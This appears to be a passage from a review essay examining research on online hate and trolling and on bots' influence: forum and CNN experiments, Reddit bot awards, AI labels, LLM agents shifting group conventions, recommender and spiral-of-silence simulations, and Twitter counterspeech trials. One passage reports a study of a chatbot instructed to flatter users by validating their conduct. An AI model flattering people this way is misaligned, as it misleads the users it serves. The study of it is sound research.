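Everyone then read a short article urging women to vote for Hillary Clinton over Bernie Sanders, and had to post at least one comment below it. The first three comments were either ordinary disagreement or trolling, such as calling Clinton a "Wall Street sellout". The researchers ran 32 copies of the discussion, eight for each combination of quiz and opening comments, so that one bad-tempered participant could not distort the results for a whole condition. Within each copy, people could read and reply to earlier comments.

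Two experts, who didn't know the conditions, labelled the resulting posts.

| | Ordinary opening comments | Troll opening comments |
|---|---|---|
| Easy quiz | 35% trolling | 47% trolling |
| Hard quiz | 49% trolling | 68% trolling |

A bad mood or a bad thread alone raised trolling by 12 to 14 percentage points, and the two together nearly doubled trolling. A post's position in the discussion made no difference, which suggests that the tone set at the start persisted.

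Only 36 percent of readers' votes on the troll comments were upvotes, compared with 90 percent for the ordinary comments. People therefore trolled more after reading comments that most voters disliked. This fits the conclusion from the German forum that others' example encourages people more than disapproval restrains them. But it would also happen if irritated readers were hitting back, and the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

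Even in the mildest condition, the experts rated 35 percent of comments as trolling, because they counted sarcasm and off-topic remarks and the article was about a bitter primary. These figures are not estimates of the share of ordinary people who would post hate.

Cheng and colleagues also analysed 16.5 million comments on the news site CNN.com from December 2012 to August 2013, treating a comment as trolling if another user had flagged it as abusive. About a quarter of flagged posts came from users with no earlier flags. In pairs of conversations under the same article, other users' later posts were flagged 9.6 percent of the time when the first comment had been flagged and 5.9 percent when it had not. The more flagged posts a thread already had, the more likely the next post was to be flagged. When the fifth post came from someone new to the thread, it had a 2 percent chance of being flagged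 if none of the first four had been, 7 percent if one had, and 49 percent if all four had.

A statistical model using only the preceding posts in the discussion ranked a random flagged post above a random unflagged one 74 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for a model using only the writer's own history. By this measure, the preceding posts predicted flagged posts better than the writer's history did.

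The CNN figures are observational, and comparing threads under the same article does not remove every difference between them. A comment that gets flagged may also attract people who like to argue. Flags also depend on readers as well as on what commenters write, since someone who has just flagged one comment probably reads the next more critically. The experiment is better evidence of cause, and the CNN data mainly make it plausible that something similar happens on a real site.

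These findings seem to conflict with those from the German forums. Cheng and colleagues found that many people will troll, whereas Álvarez-Benjumea found that mostly people who already hold hostile views write hate. Both can be right, because anyone in a bad mood can be rude about a politician, but writing that refugees are parasites usually takes some prior dislike of refugees. Toxic bots might therefore make a wide range of people ruder, while hateful bots would draw hateful comments from fewer people.

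### From forum comments to bots

These experiments gave readers no reason to think that a comment was automated. But software chose the comments in the German threads and showed them to readers, much as a bot would if it copied real people's comments and posted them under ordinary usernames. The results should therefore apply to a bot that readers take for a person, if the setting is otherwise similar. They don't show how people would respond to a labelled bot or one they had begun to suspect.

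In the forum, the hateful comments stood directly above the box in which participants had to write, and there were only a few other comments to read. But the suspected bots in the Arabic Twitter sample rarely replied to anyone, so most of their hate would have appeared as separate tweets that a user could scroll past. If bots write 11 percent of the hateful comments in threads like the forum's, as they did of the hateful tweets in the Arabic sample, and effects add up evenly, removing only the bots' comments would lower average hostility by about 0.04 points on the nine-point scale (0.11 × 0.39). The CNN pattern suggests that effects may not add up evenly, in which case bots that add to an already hostile thread would matter more than this figure implies.

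The participants were also paid strangers who met once and had no reputation to protect. Members of an established group know its habits from years of experience, so a hateful newcomer may have little influence on them. But they also return daily, and a bot could show them hate each time, which a ten-minute session can't reproduce. The experiments don't show which of these differences matters more.

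Requiring everyone to comment made the results cleaner, but it hid whether people would have chosen to comment at all. That choice matters on a real platform, where most readers write nothing. The Romanian survey by Corbu and colleagues suggested that hateful posts make people less willing to join in. If moderate users stop commenting and only the emboldened ones continue, a thread will become more hateful than a forum with compulsory comments would predict, and it will mislead anyone who reads it as a sample of opinion. Wuestenenk et al. (2024), in *How do personal opinions relate to online expressions*, make a similar point about ethnic minorities. If people adjust what they write to match other users, a discussion can look uniform or even extreme while their personal opinions remain varied.

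The German research did not measure liking or sharing, which Albadi and colleagues asked about along with writing. Cheng and colleagues let participants vote on each other's posts, and 75 percent of those votes were upvotes after the hard quiz and troll comments, against 79 percent after the easy quiz and ordinary comments. That difference could be chance, and it covers all posts, so it does not show whether people became more willing to upvote trolling. The closest measure to a like in the German research is the one-euro donation, which took a click and cost participants nothing, and hateful comments did not change how often people made it. None of these forums let people share a hateful comment with a new audience, although sharing is how most of the Russian accounts' tweets reached American users in 2016.

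## Whether people follow bots as they follow people

The German forum experiments left open whether people take less notice of accounts they know or suspect are automated. Earlier research reviewed by Tsvetkova and colleagues is mixed. People are as polite to computers as to other people and can be led by robots to conform, but they feel less gratitude and anger toward machines. Reddit users who reply to obvious joke bots imitate the bots' words and tone. This is weaker evidence of influence than it seems, because people tend to answer a joke with a joke, whether a person or a bot told it.

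The recent experiments that come closest to comparing bots with people used harmless material, such as household tips, a token game and descriptions of a geometric figure. They show how people respond to machines, but not whether hate from a machine affects people the way hate from a person does.

### Awards from people and from bots

In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave awards to Reddit users from two kinds of account between April 2025 and January 2026. An award is a badge that appears publicly under a post, and each one cost the researchers a dollar. Software ran all the accounts, but some looked like an ordinary user's and opened their message with "Hi, Reddit stranger", while others announced "I'm a bot, beep boop". The message then gave one of four reasons for the award: the recipient's clear reasoning,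 their empathy, their moral integrity, or a win in that day's lottery. That made eight kinds of award, and a ninth group of users received nothing.

The researchers expected bots to have more influence than people when they praised logic or cited a lottery, and less when they praised empathy or morals, which people tend to think machines lack.

The researchers picked recent posts and comments by fairly inexperienced users in 12 large forums on subjects such as personal finance, books and travel, and screened out sensitive topics. They randomly assigned the 2,442 users to the nine groups, with 263 to 275 in each. Then they compared what each user did in the 12 hours after the award with what they had done in the week before.

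Recipients were significantly more likely to write back to an apparent person than to a bot, so they noticed who had sent the award. But no kind of award made people post more than the control group. The only significant changes in what recipients posted were declines. People told by a bot that they had won a lottery posted less than the control group (p = 0.027), wrote fewer words (p = 0.009) and used a less positive tone (p = 0.037).

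This backfire may well be due to chance. The researchers had planned to correct for the number of tests they ran, but reported uncorrected results. If eight useless treatments are each compared with a control group on one outcome, at least one will look significant about a third of the time (1 − 0.95⁸ = 0.34, if the tests are independent). Under the planned correction, the smallest of the eight p-values would have to be below 0.00625, but it was 0.009. The result for tone also rests on the 545 people who had written at least 50 words both before and after, or 50 to 68 per group. The effect of the lottery message did not differ significantly between a bot and an apparent person, and this comparison isolates the effect of the source.

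Oda and colleagues also looked for changes in how other users responded to the recipients' later posts. Those posts drew more votes than the control group's only when an apparent person had praised the recipient's moral integrity (p = 0.048), and this effect disappears after correction. Other users could see the badge but not who had given it, so any effect on them had to come through the recipient. So the experiment can't show whether bystanders follow a bot.

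Who sent an award, a bot or a person, affected whether people wrote back, but the awards had so little influence that there was almost no effect for the source to change. Finding no effect from either kind of account doesn't show that bots and people are equally influential. An earlier Reddit experiment found that awards increased effort, but its awards were anonymous, it had about three times as many people per group, and it took place before Reddit overhauled its award system.

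An award resembles a like, so the result is weak evidence that bots don't encourage hate by liking hateful posts. But approval may matter more to someone who has posted a slur and is waiting to see how others react than to someone who has posted a frugal recipe and doesn't need reassurance that it is acceptable.

Bots may have more effect when they comment. INFORMS's *Research Finds AI-Powered Bots Increase Social Media Post Engagement* describes a study of CommentRobot, an automated commenter on the Chinese platform Weibo. The researchers analysed 106,000 posts by 64,000 users from January 2024 and ran a randomised experiment with 348 people. Bot comments increased human engagement with a post, though people often responded to one another rather than to the bot. Users did not post more overall. A hateful bot might start an argument among people in the same way, but the researchers measured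 the amount of engagement, not its tone.

### What a label changes

In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut tested the effect of a label by grouping three people with one bot and telling the people either that the fourth player was human or that it was an AI. In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and decided how many to put into a shared pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four players. Each token therefore returned only 0.375 tokens to the player who gave it, so a selfish player would keep everything, although the group does best if everyone gives. The bot always gave everything, always gave nothing, or matched the group's previous average.

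The 236 participants adjusted their contributions to what the group had given in the previous round, about equally under both labels. The researchers had predicted less cooperation with an AI, but they could rule out a label effect of more than 5 tokens (about 0.24 SD) in either direction. A small effect remains possible. The label also had no detectable effect on how much participants thought it was appropriate to give.

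Players saw only the total in the pot, so they could not single out the supposed AI's actions and discount them. Like counts and trending topics work the same way, because readers see a total without knowing how much of it came from bots. But when a reply comes from an account marked as a bot, readers know exactly which words to ignore.

People may not ignore a bot even when they know it is one. For *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), researchers recruited 2,800 people to discuss a personal dispute for eight turns with a chatbot instructed to treat their conduct as reasonable. Some saw no label, some saw "This chatbot is AI, not human", and others saw a warning about flattery, with or without a statement of the harm it can do. The labels changed how people perceived the chatbot, but not its influence on how right they felt or how willing they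 were to repair the relationship. Most participants probably already knew they were talking to software, so they may have learned little from the plain AI label. The result still suggests that a bigot could find a bot's agreement comforting while knowing that it is a bot.

Labels on social media posts have had more effect, at least on what people say about the posts. In *Use of bot and content flags to limit the spread of misinformation*, 299 American participants thought less of tweets when flags marked them as misinformation from bots, although the effect was weaker among frequent social media users. Because the flags combined both labels, the drop may have had more to do with the misinformation label than with the bot label.

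Americans are more likely to attribute a political tweet to a bot when it disagrees with their own side. If the same is true of hate, tolerant readers would be the most likely to recognize a hateful bot, but they were already the least likely to follow it. The prejudiced users a tolerant bot is meant to reach would be the most likely to suspect that it is a bot.

The evidence closest to hate comes from *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), in which chatbots talked with people about the toxic comments they had posted. Many participants took the conversation seriously, and several thanked the bot. Some called their own posts toxic but didn't care, or thought their targets deserved it. When people felt the bot was judging them, they often left quickly or became hostile. The researchers suggest that some rhetorical strategies may work less well for a bot than for a person. A pleasant conversation does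 not show that someone will post less abuse afterwards, but the hostile reactions suggest that a bot that reprimands people risks provoking them.

### Groups that include language models

The award and label experiments involved one apparent bot at a time, but a platform may have many. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, varied the share of language models in groups of 24 that were forming a convention for describing a picture.

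Everyone saw the same tangram, an abstract figure made of geometric pieces. In each of 40 rounds, the software paired group members at random, and each partner wrote one sentence describing the figure. The partners then saw each other's sentences and a score for how similar they were. People earned more money for higher scores. Participants knew that a partner might be an AI but not how many AIs were in the group. No one told the group what to call the figure, so any agreement had to come from these exchanges.

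The table shows how similar the group's descriptions were in the last round, on a scale where 1 means identical. Two of the figures come from the percentage changes the researchers report.

| Language models in the group | People | Models | Final similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 0 | 0.695 |
| 12.5% | 21 | 3 | about 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 16 | 8 | 0.534 |
| 50% | 12 | 12 | about 0.59 |
| 75% | 6 | 18 | 0.725 |

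Agreement rose slightly with three models, fell sharply with eight or twelve, and recovered with eighteen. Chen and colleagues explain this by who adapted to whom. The models began with similar descriptions because they shared the same training, and they changed their wording less than people did. Three models were too few to change the group's description and mostly adapted to it. With eight or twelve, two wordings competed, and people moved toward the models' wording but not far enough for everyone to agree. With eighteen, the models' wording was the norm and the remaining people adopted it.

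The group with three models and the group with eighteen reached about the same level of agreement, but the first group's descriptions used words like "rabbit" and "sit", while the second's used words like "triangle" and "asymmetrical". Although people in the second group had followed the group's norm, they agreed less with the final description when asked about it afterwards (p = 0.004). They also tended to think that AI had led the group to it, though this difference was not quite significant (p = 0.060).

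Participants also looked back at some of their rounds, guessed whether each partner had been a person or an AI, and rated how willing they would be to adopt that partner's description. Their willingness was about 0.46 points lower on a five-point scale when they believed the partner was an AI (95 percent interval 0.25 to 0.67). The difference reversed in the group with eighteen models, but that group had only six people. The guesses may also have been partly a reaction to the descriptions, since someone who disliked a dull list of triangles might have concluded that a machine wrote it.

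Judging by the head counts, the researchers ran one group for each share of models, which is a serious weakness. Forty rounds of chance pairings could lead two identical groups to different levels of agreement, so a single group can't show what is typical. The best-supported part of the curve is the dip in agreement when models make up a third of the group. The researchers ran two more groups with eight models each, telling the models in one to copy their partners more and those in the other to stick to their own wording. Neither group showed a statistically significant improvement in agreement. The models told to stick to their own wording lowered agreement by a further 9.6 percent and more than doubled a measure of their influence on the group's ideas relative to its vocabulary. With a smaller and less capable model, agreement rose to 0.725 and the models had less influence, so newer models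 might have more.

Players had no stake in what the tangram was called and earned money for matching their partners, whereas people have prior feelings about religious groups and are not paid to agree with strangers. However, the models did not need to persuade anyone, and the same may be true of hateful bots. The models were numerous, alike and consistent, as a network of hateful bots repeating one message would be.

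### Activity that passes for popularity

Bots can help spread a post even if nobody believes them. Recommender systems, which choose what each user sees, treat clicks, likes and shares as signs of interest. By liking one another's posts, bots can push those posts into the feeds of people who have never come across the bots.

In *CoSimRec*, Li, Shao and Lyu (2026) simulated a promotion campaign with 200 users and 1,000 items, based on real records of news reading, film ratings and music listening. Coordinated accounts promoted 40 of the items by interacting with them 1,120 times over 30 steps. The researchers then counted how many of the ten places in each ordinary user's list went to the promoted items, and compared this with an identical run without the campaign.

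When the recommender chose items at random, the campaign made almost no difference. When it ranked them by popularity, the promoted items' share of places rose by 14 percentage points with the film data and 47 with the music data. The campaign therefore depended on a ranking that rewards activity. Fake profiles had less effect on a more sophisticated recommender, which learned from the links between users and films. Adding them at rates of up to 15 percent did almost nothing, and a rate of 25 percent gained about 3.5 points. Being shown a film is also very different from being persuaded by a hateful post, and the simulated users followed rules that the researchers had not fitted to real behaviour.

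Pescetelli, Barkoczi and Cebrian (2022), in *Bots influence opinion dynamics without direct human-bot interaction*, simulated 100 people with opinions between 0 and 1, averaging near 0.5, and one bot whose opinion stayed at 0.8. At each step, a recommender showed everyone the opinion it predicted they were most likely to engage with, having learned from what everyone, including the bot, had engaged with before. People were more likely to engage with strong opinions and with ones close to their own, and they changed their minds only when they engaged.

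Under the model's rule, people who lean the same way push one another further. Someone at 0.50 who engages with the bot moves to 0.56, and to 0.62 if they engage with it again. If they then engage with someone expressing 0.60, they move to 0.64, which is more extreme than either of them was.

The researchers compared runs that were identical except for the bot and found that it shifted almost everyone's opinion by 11 to 15 percentage points. On average, only about two people engaged with the bot at each step, so the researchers concluded that most of its influence was indirect. But two people a step over some 90 steps is about 180 encounters, or nearly two for every person, so many people may have met the bot directly. Both runs used the recommender, so the comparison can't separate the recommender's effect from that of opinions passing from person to person. The model supports the idea that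 a few stubborn accounts can sway an undecided population, but provides less support for the claim that the recommender is the reason.

### The spiral of silence

Bots could also change what people say without changing what they think. According to the spiral of silence theory, which Noelle-Neumann proposed in 1974, people who believe they are outnumbered stop speaking for fear of isolation. Their silence makes their side look even smaller, so others on that side fall silent too, and the view of a louder minority may come to dominate.

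Ross, Pilz and colleagues (2019), in *Are social bots a real threat?*, built an agent-based model of this process, a simulation in which many simulated people, called agents, follow simple rules. Cabrera, Ross and colleagues (2021), in *The influence of community structure on opinion expression*, set out the rules:

- Each agent is for or against something, with equal probability, and never changes its mind.
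- Each has a fixed willingness to self-censor, drawn at random between 0 and 1.
- At each step, an agent counts the neighbours who are openly supporting its opinion (s) and openly opposing it (o). It ignores silent neighbours. The climate it perceives is (s − o) / (s + o), or 0 if everyone is silent.
- The agent adds this number to its raw confidence, r, which cannot fall below 0. Its confidence is then 2 / (1 + e^(−r)) − 1, which always lies between 0 and 1.
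- It speaks if its confidence is greater than its willingness to self-censor, and otherwise stays silent.

For example, an agent with a raw confidence of 1 and a willingness to self-censor of 0.4 has two neighbours speaking for its opinion and two against, so the climate is 0. Its confidence is 0.46, above 0.4, so it speaks. If one bot joins the other side, the climate becomes (2 − 3) / 5 = −0.2, raw confidence falls to 0.8 and confidence to 0.38, so the agent goes silent. At the next step, its two allies each hear one supporter fewer and may go silent too. A bot need never lose confidence, so it can keep up the pressure indefinitely.

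In Ross and colleagues' model, the best-connected agent's opinion prevailed 60 to 70 percent of the time. Bots making up 2 to 4 percent of the network could tip the opinion climate in two out of three cases, depending on their position and the network's density. If this means that the bots' side won two-thirds of the time, the effect is smaller than it sounds, because in an evenly split population either side would win about half the time without bots.

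The even split is also the most favourable setting for bots. When Cabrera and colleagues made the split less even, the smaller side found it much harder to keep speaking, and below about 30 percent it went almost completely silent. A few bots might therefore tip a close argument over immigration, but they would have more trouble making an unpopular hatred look normal. Separate communities also protected minority opinions. In a network of two communities, about 2.5 percent of agents with the minority opinion were still speaking at the end, compared with up to 10 percent in a network of ten communities. This separation could shelter either tolerant or hateful users.

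When applied to hate, the model's least certain assumption is that people judge the climate of opinion from the posts around them and count bots as people. Cabrera and colleagues cite evidence that what people see online only slightly affects their view of public opinion. In the German experiment by Schäfer and colleagues, hateful comments did not raise readers' estimates of how many people disliked Muslims or gay people. Readers who recognised a bot could also ignore it when judging public opinion, which agents in the model cannot do.

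The rules work the same way for tolerant bots. Enough of them in the right places could make prejudiced people feel outnumbered and stop posting, and could encourage people who had been afraid to object. But the agents never change their minds, so none of this would make them less prejudiced.

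## Accounts that reprimanded hateful users on Twitter

In the simulations by Ross and colleagues, bots silenced people by making the other side look bigger. On Twitter, researchers have tested a smaller intervention, in which one account replies to one hateful tweet and objects to it. In four field experiments between 2015 and 2022, they found people who had just posted hate, randomly chose who would get a reply, and tracked everyone's posts for about a month. Some of the researchers called their accounts "bots", but people largely ran them, and few recipients seem to have suspected that the accounts weren't genuine. The results therefore mainly show how hateful users react to a reprimand that seems to come from a person.

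### The race and following of the person objecting

Munger (2016), in *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*, tested whether the effect of a reprimand depends on who gives it. In August and September 2015, he looked for Twitter users who had aimed an anti-Black slur at another user. To exclude one-time offenders, he required that at least 3 percent of a user's tweets contain an offensive word, a rate that only a quarter of ordinary accounts reached. He also excluded apparent minors and pairs of users who seemed to be friends, and restricted the sample to white men, which left 242 people.

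Munger assigned 51 of the users to a control group and between 44 and 50 to each of four kinds of account. Every account showed the same cartoon man in smart clothes, with either light or dark skin and a name to match. Some accounts had no more than 10 followers, and others had 500 to 550 that Munger had bought. One of these accounts replied within 24 hours of the slur, addressing the user as "man" and reminding him that such language hurts real people.

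Only the white account with many followers clearly reduced use of the slur. Compared with the control group, the men it had reprimanded used the slur 0.26 fewer times a day over the first week, 0.16 fewer over the first two weeks and 0.11 fewer over the first month. Munger detected no effect after two months. He estimates that these 50 men used the slur 186 fewer times in the first month, or 3.7 fewer each, though a reduction of 0.11 a day implies about 3.3.

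More than half of the month's reduction came in the first week, when there were 0.26 fewer slurs a day, or 1.8 fewer in total. For the rest of the month, the reduction was only about 0.06 a day.

Munger had predicted that this account would work best, which makes the result more credible. But one of the four accounts had to have the largest estimated effect, and the other three also seemed to reduce slurs, though by amounts too small to distinguish from zero. A significant effect for one account but not another doesn't establish that their effects differ, especially with about 50 people in each group.

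The effect also appeared only among the 158 users who gave neither a name nor a photograph of themselves. This makes it harder to conclude that white men listen to other white men, because these users' race and sex are the hardest to check. Among the 84 who gave a name, a photograph or both, no account reduced the slurs, and a reprimand from the Black account with few followers increased them by 0.28 a day in the first week. Munger had expected the opposite, because he thought more anonymous people would care less about a group's norms. There were only about 17 identifiable users per group, so the increase could be due to chance.

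About 30 percent of the reprimanded men replied, some with more abuse, and the reply rate was similar whichever account had reprimanded them. Munger suspects that this backlash hid part of the benefit in the first week.

Some of the men's accounts disappeared during the study, and Munger counted them as posting no slurs from then on. This could have made the most successful reprimanding account look more effective than it was, because 18 percent of the accounts it reprimanded disappeared, compared with 4 percent of those reprimanded by the Black account with many followers. When he instead assumed that the missing men had carried on as before, the first week's reduction fell only from 0.26 to 0.25 slurs a day.

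### An appeal to a shared religion

Siegel and Badaan (2020), in *#No2Sectarianism*, studied the setting closest to the one in which Albadi and colleagues had asked about tolerant bots. The 957 users in their study, mostly in the Gulf states, had posted slurs against Shia Muslims. One of these slurs, "Rejectionist", implies that Shia Muslims have rejected true Islam. In February 2018 the researchers used the account of an invented Gulf user called Mohammed Ahmed to send some users one of five messages, and sent a control group nothing. One message only criticised the tweet. The others appealed to a shared Arab or religious identity, each with or without an endorsement from elites, such as religious leaders.

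Only the elite-endorsed appeal to shared religion consistently reduced anti-Shia tweets. The table compares its effect with what the average user in the whole sample had posted over an equally long period before the message.

| Days after the message | Anti-Shia tweets per user beforehand | Effect of the message | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | −0.95 | −1.41 to −0.48 |
| 2 to 7 | 2.02 | −1.63 | −2.76 to −0.49 |
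| 8 to 14 | 2.82 | −2.82 | −4.42 to −1.22 |
| 15 to 30 | 4.93 | −6.41 | −10.06 to −2.75 |

These effects are suspiciously large. They add up to 11.8 fewer anti-Shia tweets per user over 30 days, when the average user had posted only 10.6 in the 30 days before. Part of the explanation is that the control group's count rose by about 3.4, so the treated group's count did not have to fall by the full 11.8.

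But a rising control group can't explain the first day, when the control group hardly changed and the treated group's count fell by 0.93. A count can't fall below zero, so the treated group must have averaged at least 0.93 anti-Shia tweets the day before, compared with 0.78 for the whole sample, which means it started out more hateful by chance. Groups that start unusually high tend to move back toward the average even without a message, so the simple comparison probably exaggerates the message's effect.

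Siegel and Badaan also fitted a model that adjusts for each user's earlier count. If its coefficients are on a logarithmic scale, as their negative signs imply, the message cut anti-Shia tweets by between 52 and 75 percent, depending on the period, which is still by far the largest effect in the four experiments. The effect also remains when they count suspended or deleted accounts as posting nothing, although the estimated effect for the last two weeks falls from 6.4 tweets to 5.2.

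In a separate analysis of the 183 users in Yemen, Syria and Iraq, the message had no statistically significant effect. The researchers suggest that a stranger's criticism may have little influence on people living with sectarian violence. They also mention the small sample, which seems the more likely explanation because the estimated effect for the last two weeks was almost as large there as in the Gulf (6.2 fewer tweets, compared with 6.7).

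The message that only criticised the tweet had no clear effect overall, but two groups of users reacted in opposite ways. On the first day, it cut anti-Shia tweets by 0.88 among users who followed relatively few people posting such content, and raised them by 0.64 among users who followed many. Both changes were statistically significant, but neither clearly lasted into the second half of the month. The increase fits the worry that a tolerant bot will struggle where hostility is the norm. The endorsed religious message reduced hate in both groups.

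The researchers tested the appeals in a survey experiment with 500 Lebanese adults who had not posted the hate. The endorsed religious appeal made respondents rate sectarian tweets 1.1 points less favourably than the control average of 4.4, but did not clearly change their stated likelihood of sharing them. An appeal to national identity without an endorsement made the ratings 0.8 points more favourable.

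A bot can remind Sunni and Shia Muslims that they share a religion, but this approach is difficult to apply to Albadi and colleagues' question. In their sample of Arabic tweets, the highest rate of hate was against Jews, and a bot cannot remind a Muslim user that he and a Jewish target are both Muslims. It could appeal to a broader identity, such as belief in one God, but the weak results for Arab identity suggest that not every shared label works.

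### Empathy, humour, warnings and disapproval

In *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech*, Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues (2021) varied the message while keeping the speaker the same. Between November 2020 and January 2021 they replied to English-language tweets that attacked immigrants or ethnic minorities. Their six accounts had about 100 followers each and gave no hint of sex, ethnicity or nationality.

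Of the 1,350 users in the final sample, 259 received an empathetic reply, such as "For African Americans, it really hurts to see people use language like this", and 269 received a warning, such as "remember that your friends and family can see this tweet too". Another 284 received a humorous reply, a picture of an animal with a caption telling them to stop tweeting. The remaining 538 received no reply.

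Users in the empathy group were 8.4 percentage points (0.21 SD) more likely to delete the original tweet. They also posted fewer xenophobic tweets over the next four weeks, a reduction of 0.10 SD. Humour and warnings had no consistent effect.

The second result is easier to judge in posts. It comes to 1.3 fewer xenophobic tweets per user in four weeks, or about one fewer every three weeks. Since 0.10 SD is 1.3 tweets, one SD is about 13, and the standard error of 0.054 SD is about 0.7 tweets. The 95 percent interval is therefore:

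1.3 ± 1.96 × 0.7, or from 2.7 fewer tweets to 0.1 more

If the estimate is right, a thousand such replies would prevent about 1,300 xenophobic tweets over the following month. That could be worthwhile if the replies are easy to send, although hardly any individual's behaviour would noticeably change.

Users in the empathy group may have become less active rather than more tolerant. They posted 91.6 fewer tweets in total, about 70 for each xenophobic tweet avoided, and the xenophobic share of their tweets did not clearly fall. Hangartner and colleagues had planned to analyse that share, and their separate analyses of xenophobic tweets and total tweets were exploratory. After correction for the number of outcomes, neither of these two effects was statistically significant (p = 0.112 for both), and the effect on deletion was borderline (p = 0.053).

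The same group tested empathy further in a second experiment a year later. Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups*, replied to xenophobic tweets by people in the United States between November 2021 and January 2022, and analysed 2,102 of the senders. A control group of 632 got no reply. The other users received one of four kinds of message:

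- A disapproving message told the sender not to use such language and added that "Twitter is a much nicer place when we respectfully tweet our opinions".
- Another asked the sender to imagine reading the tweet as a member of the group it attacked.
- A third began "Think about the last time someone attacked you on Twitter" and compared that experience with the target's.
- The last told the sender that the writer's own friend or colleague from the targeted group had received tweets like this and that they always hurt.

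The last three replies ask the sender to see the tweet from the target's side. Taken together, they raised the share of people who deleted the tweet from 5.1 to 8.7 percent (0.14 SD), or one extra deletion for every 28 replies. After the disapproval reply, the share was 6.6 percent, and the difference from 5.1 percent could be due to chance.

In percentage points, the effect on deletion is less than half of what Hangartner and colleagues found. But deletion was more common in their sample, where the reported figures imply that about a fifth of users deleted the tweet, so the later experiment's proportional increase is at least as large. Deletion may not achieve much in either experiment, since many of the people who would ever see the tweet may already have seen it by then.

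The messages did not clearly reduce later hate. Over four weeks, xenophobic tweets made up 0.6 percent of the control group's posts and 0.3 percent of posts by users who had received any kind of reply. The difference was not statistically significant for the perspective messages (p = 0.178) or for disapproval (p = 0.093). The estimated effect of the perspective messages, a fall of 0.084 SD, is close to the earlier estimate of 0.10. Both experiments are compatible with a small real effect that neither was large enough to measure precisely. Gennaro and colleagues found little evidence that users posted less overall, so the drop in posting seen in the first experiment may have been due to chance.

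They also measured how often other users liked and retweeted the xenophobic tweets. Over the four weeks, these tweets averaged 1.98 likes in the control group, 0.91 if they received a perspective message and 1.50 if they received disapproval. The reduction in likes after perspective messages was statistically significant before correction (p = 0.040) but not after it (p = 0.080). Retweets averaged 0.28 in the control group, 0.14 after perspective messages and 0.10 after disapproval, and either difference from the control group could be due to chance.

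Part of the fall in likes is automatic, because the researchers counted a deleted tweet as having no likes, but this part is probably small. If the extra 3.6 percent of tweets that people deleted would otherwise have received the usual 1.98 likes, deleting them lowers the average by only about 0.07, out of a total fall of 1.06. The rest may come from onlookers who read the reply and decided not to like the tweet. A few popular tweets can change such averages a lot, but the researchers got similar results when they reduced the influence of outliers.

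Of the 418 replies from reprimanded users, 13 were apologetic, 180 repeated the hate or attacked the account that had reprimanded them, and 225 were neutral. No kind of reprimand clearly provoked more hostility than the others.

### Where the experiments disagree

| Experiment | Users | What the researchers varied | What worked best | Change in hateful posts per user over about a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
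| Munger | 242 | Apparent race and number of followers | White account with many followers | 3.3 to 3.7 fewer slurs |
| Siegel and Badaan | 957 | Shared identity and elite endorsement | Shared religion with endorsement | 11.8 fewer tweets, probably an overestimate |
| Hangartner and colleagues | 1,350 | Empathy, warning or humour | Empathy | 1.3 fewer tweets |
| Gennaro and colleagues | 2,102 | Disapproval or three perspective messages | Perspective messages, for deletion | No clear change |

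The two largest experiments found the smallest effects, possibly because small experiments tend to exaggerate effects or because the users differed. Siegel and Badaan's users had posted more than ten anti-Shia tweets a month on average, so they had plenty of room to improve. The researchers also measured hateful tweets differently. Some counted uses of a single slur, while others counted tweets that matched a dictionary and scored high on Perspective's measure of severe toxicity, so the effects in the last column are only roughly comparable.

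Munger concluded that the speaker's standing matters, while Hangartner and colleagues found an effect using accounts with no visible identity and few followers. Both could be right. Munger's message, that real people were being hurt, also appealed to empathy, and all four of his accounts seemed to reduce slurs. If such appeals have a small effect whoever makes them, groups of 50 users would usually be too small to detect it. A respected speaker from the reprimanded user's own group could add to that effect.

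Siegel and Badaan's results are harder to fit in. Their invented user had the right background for most recipients, but his appeals had no measurable effect without an endorsement. Their effect seemed to depend on whose authority he could cite. Siegel and Badaan suggest that religious leaders act as social referents, people others look to when working out what is acceptable. But in the English-language experiment, warning senders that friends and family were reading had no effect, although their opinions should matter too. Perhaps senders had already accepted that their relatives might see the tweet, or used accounts their relatives didn't know about.

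The evidence that empathy works better than plain disapproval is weaker than the headline results suggest. In Gennaro and colleagues' experiment, no perspective message did statistically significantly better than disapproval on any outcome, and disapproval did at least as well on later hate and retweets. The message that compared the target's experience with the sender's own came closest, raising deletion by 0.133 SD more than disapproval did (p = 0.100). It also drew slightly fewer replies, which is a practical reason to prefer it, but that difference could also be due to chance.

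Two other studies compared types of replies. Munger (2021), in *Don’t @ Me*, replied to people in uncivil partisan arguments in October 2016 and found that messages with moral suasion reduced incivility more than messages without it. People may be more open to correction about partisan incivility than about hate speech. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* analysed more than 130,000 discussions on German Twitter over four years from 2015. Simple opinions without insults were followed by the least hate, even when they were not backed by facts. Sarcasm also sometimes helped, particularly against organised extremist groups.

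The finding about sarcasm may be compatible with the failure of humour in the randomised experiment. The experiment used a meme telling someone to stop tweeting, which is a poor test of humour, and the German study examined whole discussions rather than only the person who had posted the hate. Mocking an organised group might encourage its opponents without changing its members' minds. The German data are also observational, and people may choose to joke in discussions that were already less bitter.

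### More hate after dislikes on Gab

In *How social responses to online hate messages affect hatefulness*, Yang, Lange and colleagues (2025) studied users of Gab, a social network that is unusually welcoming to hateful posts. They recorded how other users had responded to a thousand hateful posts, then followed the posters through about 1.2 million later posts. People whose post had drawn dislikes were more hateful in their next post and over the following three months, which should worry anyone planning to reprimand hateful users. Likes, approving replies and silence were followed by less toxicity in the short term.

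The dislikes were not randomly assigned. Likes were common on Gab and dislikes were rare, so a hateful post that drew dislikes was probably unusual in some way, perhaps because it attacked other Gab users or because its author was in a quarrel. Its author might have become more hateful even without the dislikes.

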